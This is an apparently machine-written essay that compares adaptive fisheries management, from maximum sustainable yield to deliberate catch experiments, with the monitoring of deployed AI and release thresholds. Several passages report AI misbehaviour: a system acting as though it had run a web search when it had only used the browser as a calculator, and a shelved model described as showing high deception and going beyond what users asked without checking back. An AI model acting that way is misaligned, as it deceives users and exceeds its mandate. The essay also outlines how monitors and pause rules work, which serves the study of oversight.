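# What Adaptive Fisheries Management Teaches About Overseeing AI in Changing Conditions

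## How fish stocks are managed and how deployed AI is overseen

Fisheries managers decide how many fish people may take from a body of water, so that enough remain to breed and support later catches. Because they cannot count the fish, they estimate the stock, set a limit, watch what happens and revise the estimate. In adaptive management, they do this deliberately, treating each decision as provisional and using its results to improve the next one.

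People who oversee AI systems in public use have a similar job. They cannot read everything a popular system writes or check everything it does, so they judge it from samples and complaints. On that evidence they decide whether to widen its use, restrict it or withdraw it, while the system, its users and the world around them keep changing. Fisheries managers have about seventy years of experience managing populations they cannot see, often with models that turned out to be wrong, while overseers of general-purpose AI have only a few years of experience.

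### From survey to quota

A stock is a fish population that managers treat as one unit, and its total weight is its biomass. Nobody can observe biomass directly. In US federal waters, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) estimates it, because the main fisheries law governs more than 500 stocks and requires annual catch limits. According to NOAA's *State of the Science–Stock Assessments* (2025), the estimate draws on data about abundance, biology (growth, reproduction and natural deaths) and past catches.

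Scientists estimate a stock's abundance from surveys and from the fleet's own catch rates. In a survey, a vessel fishes with standard gear at sites chosen by a statistical design across the stock's whole range, including places where fishers wouldn't go. Data on catch rates, such as the weight of fish caught per hour of trawling, are plentiful, but boats go where the fish are. *Stock Assessments in Support of U.S. Fisheries* (Vieser and Karp, 2024), a training course for new members of the regional councils that manage US fisheries, illustrates the resulting problem, called hyperstability. As a stock shrinks, the remaining fish gather in the best habitat and the boats follow them, so the catch per hour can stay high while the stock collapses. A survey that also samples the poor habitat finds fewer and fewer fish there.

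All of this goes into an assessment model, a mathematical description of the stock. The model's basic equation sets next year's biomass equal to this year's, plus growth and reproduction, minus natural deaths and catch. Scientists adjust the unknown terms until the model roughly reproduces the survey and catch records, then project the stock forward under different catches. Where there is too little data for this, NOAA uses simpler methods and often sets one combined catch limit for several species.

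Scientists then compare the estimate with reference points, which are stock levels or fishing rates that trigger a change in management when crossed. In the US, "overfishing" means that the current rate of catch is too high, while "overfished" means that the stock itself is too small, whatever the current catch. Vieser and Karp give the threshold for "overfished" as half the biomass that would produce the maximum sustainable yield (MSY). MSY is the largest catch that a fleet could take every year indefinitely if the assessment model were right and conditions stayed constant.

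Fishery managers set a quota through a series of reductions. Scientists estimate the overfishing limit, the catch that would result from fishing the stock at the highest acceptable rate. Scientific advisers lower that figure to allow for errors in the estimate, and the council may lower it again because actual catches miss their targets. If the limit is 10,000 tonnes, one simple rule in Vieser and Karp's course multiplies it by 0.75 to get 7,500 tonnes. Another picks the catch that has a chosen chance, such as 40%, of exceeding the true limit, and federal guidelines cap that chance at 50%. Vieser and Karp add that the reduction should be larger when data are poor, because a simple method with little data can produce a misleadingly small error estimate.

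After the boats fish, new surveys and catch records come in and the cycle starts again, though not every year for every stock. NOAA scientists complete about 200 assessments a year, so the latest full estimate for most stocks is more than a year old.

### From monitoring to a decision about use

For AI, the loop begins after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on three workshops and 87 papers for the US standards agency NIST, gives two main reasons for monitoring systems in use. Tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings without real users, and an AI system may not respond to the same input in the same way each time. A monitor, broadly, is any automatic or human check that flags harmful behaviour by a deployed system, such as a classifier that scans conversations, a reviewer who reads a sample of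 them, or a channel for incident reports.

A random audit of an AI system is like a fishery survey. Reviewers draw conversations at random from all of the system's traffic, so the sample represents ordinary use. Incident reports are more like catch rates, since they cover only what someone noticed and took the trouble to report. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, and Rao and colleagues note that the public incident databases each use their own criteria for what counts as an incident.

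Overseers can try to estimate from such data how often harm occurs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took recent conversations between users and an earlier AI system, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new, unreleased system write the next reply. An AI grader checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as prohibited sexual content or deceiving the user about using a tool. The researchers used the share of bad replies as their forecast. After release, they ran the same grader on real traffic and compared the two rates.

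Across 60 such comparisons, the forecasts tracked the real rates closely (a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). When a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the newest system in the study, however, it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the system used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to fix. Even then, any harm the graders cannot recognise would be missing from both the forecast and the check on it, because the same graders produced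 both numbers.

Someone then has to act on the estimate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for risk assessments before and after deployment, and lists post-release monitoring among their sources. How to act on such assessments is much less settled across the AI industry than in fisheries. Participants in the NIST workshops asked for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, and said it was often unclear what anyone planned to do once a monitor had flagged something. How often to monitor is also an open question.

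Overseers also do not fully control the pressure on the system, because an AI agent's autonomy can rise without any new decision by the developer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news article on research by the AI company Anthropic, reports that new users of the coding agent Claude Code let it work without approving its individual actions in about 20% of sessions. Users grant it more autonomy as they gain experience.

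### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes oversight from control, and everything described so far is oversight. Control covers technical and operational measures that aim to prevent failures, either before a system acts or while it acts. Oversight either happens after the fact or is part of policy and management. It detects failures, repairs the damage and gives people reasons to avoid the next one. In a fishery, reviewing last year's catch is oversight, while stopping the boats when they reach the quota is control.

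Oversight and control depend on each other. An alarm that detects odd behaviour prevents nothing unless someone can then intervene, so Manheim and Homewood conclude that preventive oversight always needs some form of control. Control requires designers to know the system and the situations it will meet. Engineers can know this for a fuel injection pump, but in Manheim and Homewood's view they cannot where the context changes or nothing limits what the system may do, which describes much general-purpose AI. Oversight then has to do more, although Manheim and Homewood warn that it may not be enough either, and that it fails altogether if the overseers cannot detect errors.

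Changes in use can also make oversight that once worked fail. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose safety plan assumes that a passenger could take over in heavy rain. The plan stops working when somebody uses the car to transport children, even though the car hasn't changed.

### The comparison, row by row

The table pairs the parts of the two loops. The index in the second and third rows is an observable quantity used as a proxy for the hidden one.

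| In fisheries | In AI oversight | Part in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Stock size | The system's true reliability: how often it causes harm across all its uses | The hidden quantity |
| Survey | Random audit | An index from a designed sample, costly but covering places where nobody would otherwise look |
| Catch rate | Flagged incidents | An index from ordinary activity, plentiful but skewed by where people look |
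| Fishing pressure | Breadth or autonomy of deployment | What managers try to adjust |
| Reference point | Risk threshold | The level at which managers change course |

This comparison is provisional, since few published sources discuss fisheries and AI together in any detail and each row still needs to be checked against real fisheries and AI deployments. The third row suggests that if monitors look only for harms that overseers already know about, the number of flagged incidents can stay flat while new harms spread, much as a steady catch rate can hide a shrinking stock.

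### Three ways conditions change

Both loops use past data to guide present decisions, and both work less well when present conditions stop resembling past ones. In AI, distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system, or its monitor, and those in which it now operates. Surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sort shifts by what has changed. Here, *x* is the input and *y* is the right response to it.

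In one kind of change, which statisticians call covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, changes while the right response to each input, *p(y | x)*, stays the same. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives an example from monitoring. Its probes, small classifiers that work directly on a language model's internal states, perform poorly on very long inputs and on conversations with many turns.

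In another kind of shift, usually called concept shift or concept drift, the inputs look the same but the right response to them changes, so *p(y | x)* moves and *p(x)* does not. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) list new medical guidelines among the causes, since the same patient with the same readings should then receive different care. A monitor that checks only the inputs cannot detect this, however much harm follows. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests this directly on AI systems that make predictions from tables of data. The researchers left the inputs alone and scrambled which answer counted as correct. Accuracy collapsed, while their shift detector stayed at its baseline. The detector seemed to react on one dataset, but it had picked up a side effect of the sampling.

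Detecting such a change requires new cases with known right answers, and Dolin and colleagues point out that these are often late, expensive or never available. They discuss diagnostic and risk-scoring tools, not language models, but the problem is at least as hard for a chatbot, because people may disagree about the right answer. Fisheries have a similar problem. Methot, Karp and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Guidance for Estimating Reference Points Used for Stock Status Determination*, report that decades of monitoring have revealed frequent shifts in how productive stocks are. After such a shift, a catch that used to be right for a given biomass may be too high.

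The remaining kind of change happens when people alter their behaviour in response to deployment or the oversight that goes with it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gave this a formal theory. For example, a navigation system that sends every driver leaving a concert down the fastest road makes that road slow. Oversight can have the same effect. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) takes an example from the 2020 paper in which a bank screens loan applicants with a classifier, the applicants learn which payment patterns it rewards, and the patterns stop predicting who will repay.

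The theory implies that developers who keep retraining on the latest data may reach a stable point that is not the optimal one. Let *D(θ)* be the data that appear once a system with settings *θ* is in use. At a stable point, no other settings would do better on the data that the current settings produce. The optimal point is the *θ* with the lowest error on its own *D(θ)*, and the two can differ. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that retraining often finds a stable point quickly, provided the data respond smoothly to changes in the settings. Finding the optimum usually requires learning how people would respond to settings that nobody has yet deployed.

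An AI system's behaviour can change a lot even when nobody has replaced the system. In Williams and colleagues' data, misbehaviour rates typically varied more during the life of one release than from one release to the next, though updates to the system's instructions during that time make the comparison less clear.

### Four answers and three questions

Fisheries managers have four main ways of acting on an estimate they cannot fully trust. One is to use the best available assessment model to aim for a target such as MSY, and to update the model as results come in. An AI overseer would do the same by setting how widely a system is deployed according to the current best estimate of harm.

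Managers can also experiment deliberately, setting some catch levels partly to learn which explanation of the stock is right. Proposals for adaptive AI governance borrow from this idea. In deployment, overseers can similarly run a limited trial of wider permissions to learn from the results.

Managers can also set a decision rule in advance, after testing it in simulations that make many different assumptions about the fishery. This is called management strategy evaluation. For AI, the rule might specify which restriction applies at each measured rate of harm, and overseers would first test it on simulated deployments.

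Finally, managers can keep a safety margin by setting catches well below the estimated limit or closing some areas to fishing. An AI developer can do the same by giving a system less autonomy than the evidence seems to justify, or by ruling out some uses regardless of the evidence.

Choosing among these for AI depends partly on how overseers should handle shift, when their estimate describes last month's users and tools. It also depends on when they should probe, that is, depart from the currently preferred action in a limited way to gain information. Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence of robustness when a system gains substantially new abilities. Old conversations contain little about tools that nobody had yet, so overseers may learn some of what they need to know only by letting a few people use the new tools.

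The last question is how much harm a mistake may do. A bank can reverse a fraudulent payment if it discovers it in time. Manheim and Homewood treat reversibility as the main limit on oversight after the fact, provided overseers can detect the error. They think such oversight is not enough to prevent loss of control over AI, and are most concerned about settings where an accident can kill.

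## Managing by the best available model: maximum sustainable yield

The simplest of the four approaches is to treat the best available assessment model as correct until new data require a revision. Ecologists call this passive adaptive management, because managers learn from what happens to the stock but never set catches in order to learn. The usual target is maximum sustainable yield (MSY). Tsikliras and Froese (2019) trace the concept back to 1918, with mathematical versions from the 1930s and 1950s, and report that the vast majority of regional management bodies have adopted it.

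### The case for one model and one target

Others can criticize an explicit model because scientists have to write down their assumptions about growth and deaths, and anyone with the data can run the same equations and look for mistakes. A single target also makes failure easy to see. If a stock needs 500 tonnes of biomass to produce MSY and has only 200, a minister can hardly describe it as healthy, and judges or journalists can ask why the quota hasn't come down. Without a target, setting the quota becomes a negotiation between boat owners who want more fish and scientists who can only say that they are worried.

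There is also evidence that this kind of management works. *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (2020), by the fisheries scientist Ray Hilborn and colleagues, combined trends for the world's scientifically assessed stocks, which supply about half of the reported marine catch. On average, these stocks were growing and had reached proposed target levels. In regions with less-developed management, fleets caught three times as large a share of the fish each year, and stocks were half as abundant.

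The timing also fits. *Fish populations around the world are improving* (2020), an article on the Hilborn-linked site Sustainable Fisheries UW, reports that fishing pressure on assessed stocks rose until the mid-1990s and then fell. The US began to require catch limits and plans for rebuilding depleted stocks in 1996, Japan introduced assessment-based catch limits in 1997, and the EU reformed its fisheries policy in 2002. The University of Washington reported in its summary of the research that average biomass had started to rise by 2005. Of the stocks that an earlier study had counted as overfished in 2009, 78% had improved.

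Britten, Duarte and Worm (2021), in *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain*, object that the conclusion depends on how researchers average over stocks that differ greatly. Suppose one stock is at three times its target and another is at a fifth of its target. Their ordinary average is 1.6 times the target, which suggests a recovery, but their geometric mean is about 0.77 times the target, which doesn't. Neither average shows that the second stock is in serious trouble.

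Global counts that include less closely managed stocks look worse. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) reviewed 2,570 stocks in 2025 and found more than a third of them overexploited (UN News, 2025). FAO's 2026 report puts the share of sustainably fished stocks at 62.4%, down from 64.5%, although a change of method makes the two figures hard to compare. In the same report, 89.3% of stocks are sustainable in the Northeast Pacific but only 45.7% in the Mediterranean and Black Sea, according to the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fisheries (MSC, 2026). The sustainable share is higher when measured by weight, at 72.6% of landings from assessed stocks.

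The cause of the difference is harder to establish, because countries that can afford regular assessments can usually afford patrols and courts as well. Comparing rich and poor regions therefore cannot separate the effect of the model from that of enforcement. Sustainable Fisheries UW itself links the poor state of unassessed stocks to countries' lack of money and scientific capacity. The recoveries are good evidence for measuring stocks and cutting catches when stocks are low, but weaker evidence that MSY is the right target.

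### Where the number comes from

The best-known version of the calculation is the Schaefer model, which the American fisheries biologist Milner Schaefer published in 1954. It describes a stock with only two constants. One is *K*, the carrying capacity, which is the biomass at which an unfished stock stops growing. The other is *r*, the rate at which a very small stock would grow if nothing held it back. With biomass *B*, the stock's growth in a year is

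*rB(1 − B/K)*

A small stock adds little because few fish are there to breed and grow. A stock close to *K* also adds little, because the fish compete for food and space. Growth is greatest in between, where the rate at which it changes with biomass, *r − 2rB/K*, is zero. This gives *B = K/2*. Putting that back into the formula gives a growth of *r × K/2 × 1/2*, or *rK/4*. That is the MSY, because a fleet that takes exactly the year's growth leaves the stock the same size.

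A stock with *r* = 0.4 and *K* = 1,000 tonnes grows fastest at 500 tonnes of biomass, where it adds 0.4 × 500 × 0.5 = 100 tonnes a year. At 250 or 750 tonnes it adds only 75. A manager who trusts the model would bring the stock to 500 tonnes and then set a quota of 100 tonnes a year or, equivalently, let the fleet take 20% of the stock each year.

The two rules are equivalent only while the model is right. Suppose *r* falls to 0.3, perhaps because the water has warmed or a food species has declined, and nobody notices. At 500 tonnes the stock now adds 75 tonnes a year, while the fleet still catches 100. The table shows the stock under each rule, starting from 500 tonnes, adding each year's growth and subtracting the catch.

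| End of year | Stock under a fixed quota of 100 tonnes | Stock when the fleet takes 20% a year | That year's catch under the 20% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 475 | 475 | 100 |
| 5 | 369 | 413 | 85 |
| 10 | 182 | 376 | 76 |
| 12 | 60 | 367 | 74 |
| 13 | 0 | 363 | 73 |
| Long run | 0 | 333 | 67 |

Under the fixed quota, the stock is gone in the thirteenth year. The decline speeds up because a smaller stock grows less while the catch stays the same. After one year the stock is only 5% smaller, a change that an ordinary survey could easily miss. The boats fill their quota for twelve years, so anyone who judged the fishery by its landings would have no reason to worry until the end.

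Under the 20% rule the catch falls with the stock, which settles near 333 tonnes. That rate is too high for the new *r*, for which the best rate would be 15%, giving 75 tonnes a year from a stock of 500. But the fleet catches only about 8 tonnes a year less than it could, and the fishery survives. The rule needs a fresh estimate of the stock every year, and if the estimate is too high the fleet takes more than 20% without knowing it, as happened with the northern cod off Newfoundland.

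Fisheries scientists recognised the basic difficulty early. According to FAO, surplus production models such as Schaefer's treat the population as a black box in which a given fishing effort always eventually produces the same yield. In *Scientific Advice on Catch Levels* (1973), Gulland and Boerema argued that the simple concept of maximum sustainable yield was not an adequate guide for complex biological systems, and they offered several alternatives. One was the "replacement yield", the catch that leaves the stock at its present size. In the example above, it is 100 tonnes before *r* changes and 75 afterwards. Another was the catch that corresponds to a chosen harvesting rate, as in the 20% rule.

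### A limit used as a target

The example also shows why MSY is a poor target for a fixed quota even when the assessment model is correct. Suppose *r* stays at 0.4 and the quota at 100 tonnes, but one bad winter reduces the stock from 500 to 450 tonnes. The stock now adds only 99 tonnes a year, so it shrinks by one tonne in the first year and by slightly more each year after that. A stock that starts above 500 tonnes declines towards 500 and levels off, but any drop below 500 starts a slow collapse.

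With a quota of 75 tonnes, the same stock can hold steady at 750 tonnes, and it recovers from any shock that leaves it above 250. If *r* then drops to 0.3, 75 tonnes is the most the stock can add in a year, and the stock drifts down towards 500 without collapsing. Setting the quota a quarter below MSY therefore leaves just enough margin for productivity to fall by a quarter, while the full MSY quota leaves no margin for any fall.

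Ordinary error makes this worse, because managers who aim for MSY will exceed it about half the time, even if their estimates are right on average. When the catch is above MSY, the losses grow from year to year, whereas when it is somewhat below, the fleet loses only the fish it did not take.

### The anchoveta collapse

Peru's fishery for anchoveta, a small anchovy that factories grind into fishmeal, is the classic case. The fleet grew rapidly from the late 1950s, and by 1970 it was the largest single-species fishery in the world. Scientific advisers had estimated the sustainable catch at about 10 million tonnes a year. Reported landings were about 12 million tonnes in 1970 and more than 10 million in 1971, then fell to between 4 and 5 million in 1972 and less than 2 million in 1973.

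Researchers still disagree about how much of the collapse was caused by fishing. A strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the eastern Pacific, arrived in 1972. Warm surface water keeps nutrients from rising to feed the plankton that anchoveta eat, so the fish would have done badly that year under any management. Researchers who put more weight on fishing point out that the stock had survived earlier El Niños, that the number of young fish joining it was already very low at the start of 1972, and that warm water crowded the remaining fish into a cool strip near the coast, where boats could catch them in large numbers. Others see the collapse as part of a longer change in the Pacific, during which sardines replaced anchoveta for around two decades. The anchoveta came back in the 1990s.

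These explanations are compatible. In the Schaefer model, an El Niño is a sudden fall in *r*, which does more damage when the fleet is fishing harder. The estimate of about 10 million tonnes described average conditions, so a fleet large enough to take all of that in an average year was too large for a bad year. However, Peru's fleet took more than its advisers thought sustainable, so the case does not show what careful management at MSY would have done.

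### Larkin's epitaph and Finley's history

In 1977 the Canadian biologist Peter Larkin published *An Epitaph for the Concept of Maximum Sustained Yield*. According to a 2018 history of the idea on the blog A Medley of Potpourri, Larkin objected that maximum sustainable yield put populations at too much risk and ignored differences in productivity from place to place. He also objected that it treated each species in isolation, though a fleet cannot take the maximum from both a predator and its prey, and that it counted the fish landed but not the cost of catching them.

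In *All the Fish in the Sea* (2011), the historian Carmel Finley argues that the US government made MSY official policy in 1949, before scientists had shown that it worked, because it suited American foreign policy. The US wanted its tuna boats to keep fishing off Latin America, where governments were trying to push foreign fleets out. MSY helped the boats because it made fishing acceptable until it passed the maximum. According to A Medley of Potpourri, the international agreement of 1955 required a country to prove that its fish were overfished before it could exclude foreign boats.

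The political origin of maximum sustainable yield helps explain why the burden of proof fell on those who wanted less fishing, though it does not make Schaefer's algebra wrong. That burden is hard to meet in time when nobody can see the stock, which may already be in steep decline before the evidence is strong enough to convince a foreign government. In the worked example, the case for action would be weakest in the early years, when a modest cut would still have been enough.

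Managers still widely use MSY reference points, either as targets or as limits that catches should not exceed (Branch et al., 2011). The change from target to limit addresses much of Larkin's complaint about risk. The UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995 treats the fishing rate that would produce MSY as a minimum standard for a limit, and US managers now start from the catch at that rate and subtract from it, as the previous section described. The other objections are harder to meet this way. Setting a limit for each species separately still doesn't account for how species affect each other, and a limit calculated with the wrong *r* is also wrong. There is a separate dispute over whether managers should change their reference points when a stock's productivity changes.

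### Release thresholds for AI

AI developers also make release decisions by comparing a measurement with a limit, and several publish their approach in advance. Anthropic published such a framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical, for dangerous abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks. OpenAI does not release a system that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A system that reaches Critical must have safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. An internal committee recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. In May 2026, OpenAI also published a governance framework that applies parts of this approach to legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI,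 2026).

The comparison between release thresholds and MSY is an inference, and an inexact one, because a release threshold reflects how much risk a company will accept, while MSY is calculated from a growth equation. They have much the same strengths, though. A published threshold lets outsiders ask whether a system crossed it and what the company did next.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra systems in 2026 is an example of this approach. On 7 August, the company said that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI treated that uncertainty as enough reason to tighten security and slow development. This reverses the burden of proof in the 1955 fisheries agreement, under which doubt counted in favour of more fishing.

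The precautions delayed training and required substantial computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a system for good results, on the latest systems intended for release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The announcement followed a separate incident in which other OpenAI systems had exploited Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI systems. Until then, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a system used tools. The expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches. If it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false.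 Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity.

On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI had concluded that Astra, given suitable tools, could find unknown security holes and turn them into working attacks on a range of strongly defended targets, with no human directing it from one stage to the next. OpenAI prepared stronger safeguards for the release rather than abandoning it. The threshold worked like a reference point in a fishery, since crossing it changed the conditions for release without ruling it out.

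At the end of the month a safety bar did stop a release. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not go ahead with GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the system "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Jain cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what the user had asked without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that the system had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

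This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a planned product for a safety standard. That standard differs in kind from the Critical threshold that Astra had met. The Critical threshold describes what a system can do, and OpenAI published it beforehand. The standard for GPT-6.1 Astra concerned how the system behaved, and Jain's reported explanation describes the shortfall in words rather than numbers. To check the decision, or to notice if the standard changed before the next release, an outsider would need to know how OpenAI measures deception and how much it allows. Fisheries managers publish both the estimate and the reference point, which is much of what makes their targets accountable.

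### Working close to the threshold

Developers have reasons to work close to the threshold. Persistence makes an AI agent useful, but in GPT-6.1 Astra it came with unauthorised behaviour. A fleet that fishes past MSY eventually has fewer fish to catch, so its owners have some reason to hold back, but an AI system may keep becoming more useful to paying customers well past the point where it is acceptably safe.

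Aiming just below the limit is risky, as it is in a fishery, because the measurement contains errors. The worst forecast in the study by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI was about 21 times too low. Had OpenAI set a limit just above that forecast, the system would have been forecast to meet the limit and then exceeded it many times over. Most of the study's forecasts were much closer, but a developer cannot know in advance which ones will be far off.

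Repeated testing adds to the problem. Suppose a system is bad enough to fail a safety test four times out of five. If its developer tests it five times, making small changes in between that do not improve it, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A developer that releases the first version to pass will therefore tend to release systems that passed by luck. Requiring a result well below the limit, or a test that nobody used during development, would reduce this effect.

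Approving an AI system on the basis of one test before launch resembles the fixed quota of 100 tonnes in the worked example. The approval stays the same after release, even as users find new uses for the system and connect it to new tools. If overseers narrow the system's permissions as its measured rate of harm rises, their approach is closer to the 20% rule, and an error in the original estimate does less damage. This approach depends on the quality of their monitoring, just as the 20% rule depends on the annual survey.

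The comparison with a collapsing stock fits only some AI harms. Overfishing compounds because each year's excess catch leaves fewer fish to breed. A chatbot that gives bad advice slightly more often than its developer allows does slightly more harm, and the developer can correct it later. With a system that can break into well-protected computers, a single failure may be enough to cause serious harm, and there may be no gradual decline to measure.

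OpenAI has begun to rely on more than a threshold. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on the day it confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The long-term goal is a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those aviation and nuclear engineers write. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that such arguments are hard to make rigorous for AI, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability. A safety case would at least require the developer to state the assumptions behind a measurement, which in a fishery would include the value of *r*.

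## Learning by deliberate experiment: active adaptive management

Writing down an assumption, such as the value of *r*, does not show whether it is true. In the 1970s a group of ecologists argued that a manager who always takes the action that looks best may never learn whether the assumptions behind it are right. C. S. Holling, the Canadian ecologist who led the early work, thought nobody understands an ecosystem well enough to predict its response, so officials should treat each policy as a test and plan for surprises. Carl Walters and Ray Hilborn, fisheries scientists in Vancouver, worked out what this meant for catches.

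Walters and Hilborn (1975), in *Adaptive Control of Fishing Systems*, described the usual routine, in which scientists fit a curve to past records, choose the catch that looks best and hold the fishery there. Every new record then describes much the same stock size, so scientists cannot tell from the data whether a larger or smaller stock would produce more. They had mostly escaped this problem by accident, because fleets usually overfished before anyone controlled them, which left records from many stock sizes. But old records become unreliable as the water and the fish change. Walters and Hilborn thought it naive to expect detailed biological study of a stock held at one size to replace trying other sizes.

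A catch limit therefore brings in fish and produces evidence about what other limits would bring in. Engineers who design control systems call the problem of balancing these two effects dual control.

*Design of operational management strategies for achieving fishery ecosystem objectives* (Sainsbury, Punt and Smith, 2000) reports that most fisheries use passive adaptive management, under which learning can be very slow. In active adaptive management, managers change catches or other controls partly to find out sooner which explanation of the stock is right. A manager who cuts the quota because the latest stock estimate is low is managing passively, even if the cut happens to be informative.

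### One river, two explanations

Suppose that 100,000 salmon spawn in a river and 200,000 of their offspring return as adults. Every generation, the fleet catches 100,000 and leaves 100,000 to spawn. The river may be full, so that extra spawners would add no young, or it may be half empty, so that 200,000 spawners would produce 400,000 returning fish. Both explanations predict a return of 200,000 when 100,000 fish spawn, so fifty more years of perfect records at that level would not help the manager tell which is right.

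The manager can find out by letting every fish in one generation spawn. The fleet gives up that generation's catch of 100,000 fish. If the river is full, 200,000 fish return and the fleet goes back to catching 100,000. If it is half empty, 400,000 return, and from then on the fleet can catch 200,000 in every generation, 100,000 more than before, and still leave 200,000 to spawn.

If the half-empty explanation has a 20% chance of being right, the expected gain is 0.2 × 100,000 = 20,000 fish per generation. At that rate, the expected gain offsets the probe's losses after five generations, or about 20 years for sockeye salmon, whose generations last about four years.

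The answer depends on the manager's other assumptions. If crowding in a full river killed some of the young, so that only 150,000 fish returned, the fleet would lose another 50,000. The expected loss would rise to 140,000 fish and take seven generations to recover. A manager may also value later catches less than present ones. With a discount of 20% per generation, a little under 5% a year, all the future gains are worth exactly 100,000 fish today, so the probe never produces a net gain.

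### Why one trial is not enough

Returns also vary with floods, food and ocean temperature. Suppose one standard deviation of this variation doubles or halves the return, which is close to what Walters and Hilborn used in their worked solutions. The return to a full river would then lie between 100,000 and 400,000 about two thirds of the time. With 200,000 spawners in a half-empty river, it would lie between 200,000 and 800,000 equally often.

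If 400,000 fish come back after the probe, that is exactly what the half-empty explanation predicted, but a full river would also produce that many in a good year. A return of 400,000 is only about 1.65 times as likely from a half-empty river as from a full one. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, this raises the chance that the river is half empty from 20% to just 29%.

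A manager who chose the explanation whose prediction was closer to a single return would be wrong 31% of the time. Averaging four returns reduces this to 16%, and getting below 5% takes eleven. Each repeat loses the fleet another 100,000 fish if the river is full. Four trials in a row bring the expected loss to 280,000 fish, which the fleet does not recover until the seventeenth generation.

Running trials side by side is quicker. If the manager lets all the fish spawn in some rivers and allows normal fishing in similar ones, a good year at sea raises the returns in both, and the difference between them shows the effect of the extra spawners. This requires several similar rivers and a fleet willing to accept different rules in each.

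### Sockeye salmon in the Fraser River

Walters and Hilborn applied this reasoning to sockeye in the Fraser River in British Columbia. The run is very large every fourth year, and they studied the other three years. Managers were letting about 1 million fish spawn in those years, apparently because they feared that more fish would crowd the spawning grounds.

Two curves fitted the records from 1939 to 1973 about equally well. With spawners *S* and returning fish *R* in millions, the Ricker curve was

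*R = S × e^(1.9 − 0.44S)*

On this curve the return falls once there are more than about 2 million spawners. The other, a Beverton-Holt curve, rises and levels off:

*R = S / (0.1237 + 0.1025S)*

With 1 million spawners, the curves give returns of 4.3 and 4.4 million, a difference too small to detect amid the ordinary variation between good and bad years. With 3 million, they give 5.4 and 7.0 million. The existing policy kept the number of spawners in the range where the curves nearly meet.

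Finding the best policy by exact calculation was beyond the computers of the time. Walters and Hilborn used a shortcut instead:

- List the rival curves and give each a starting probability.
- List possible experiments, each long enough to show which curve is right.
- Simulate the total future catch for every pairing of experiment and curve.
- Weight the totals by the starting probabilities and choose the experiment with the highest result.

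To decide how long each experiment should last, they played a game. One acted as the manager and chose a number of spawners. The other secretly picked a curve and simulated returns from it until the manager was sure which curve it was. The table gives their totals in millions of fish, with later catches discounted by 4% per generation.

| Spawners allowed | Total catch if the Ricker curve is right | Total catch if the Beverton-Holt curve is right |
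|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million indefinitely (existing policy) | 77.2 | 92.4 |
| 1.5 million for 15 years | 77.8 | 108.2 |
| 2.0 million for 5 years | 75.4 | 110.9 |
| 3.0 million for 3 years | 71.7 | 110.6 |

Giving the Ricker curve a 70% chance makes the weighted totals about 82, 87, 86 and 83 million. The modest experiment, with 1.5 million spawners, has the highest total, and it slightly beats the existing policy even if the Ricker curve is certain to be right. Walters and Hilborn concluded that the managers must have had some other curve in mind, or some aim other than the largest long-term catch. They advised the modest experiment unless there was considerable confidence in the Beverton-Holt curve, in which case 2 million spawners for several years would be better. They put the point where the better choice changes at a 40% chance for the Ricker curve, although the totals in the table imply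 about 53%.

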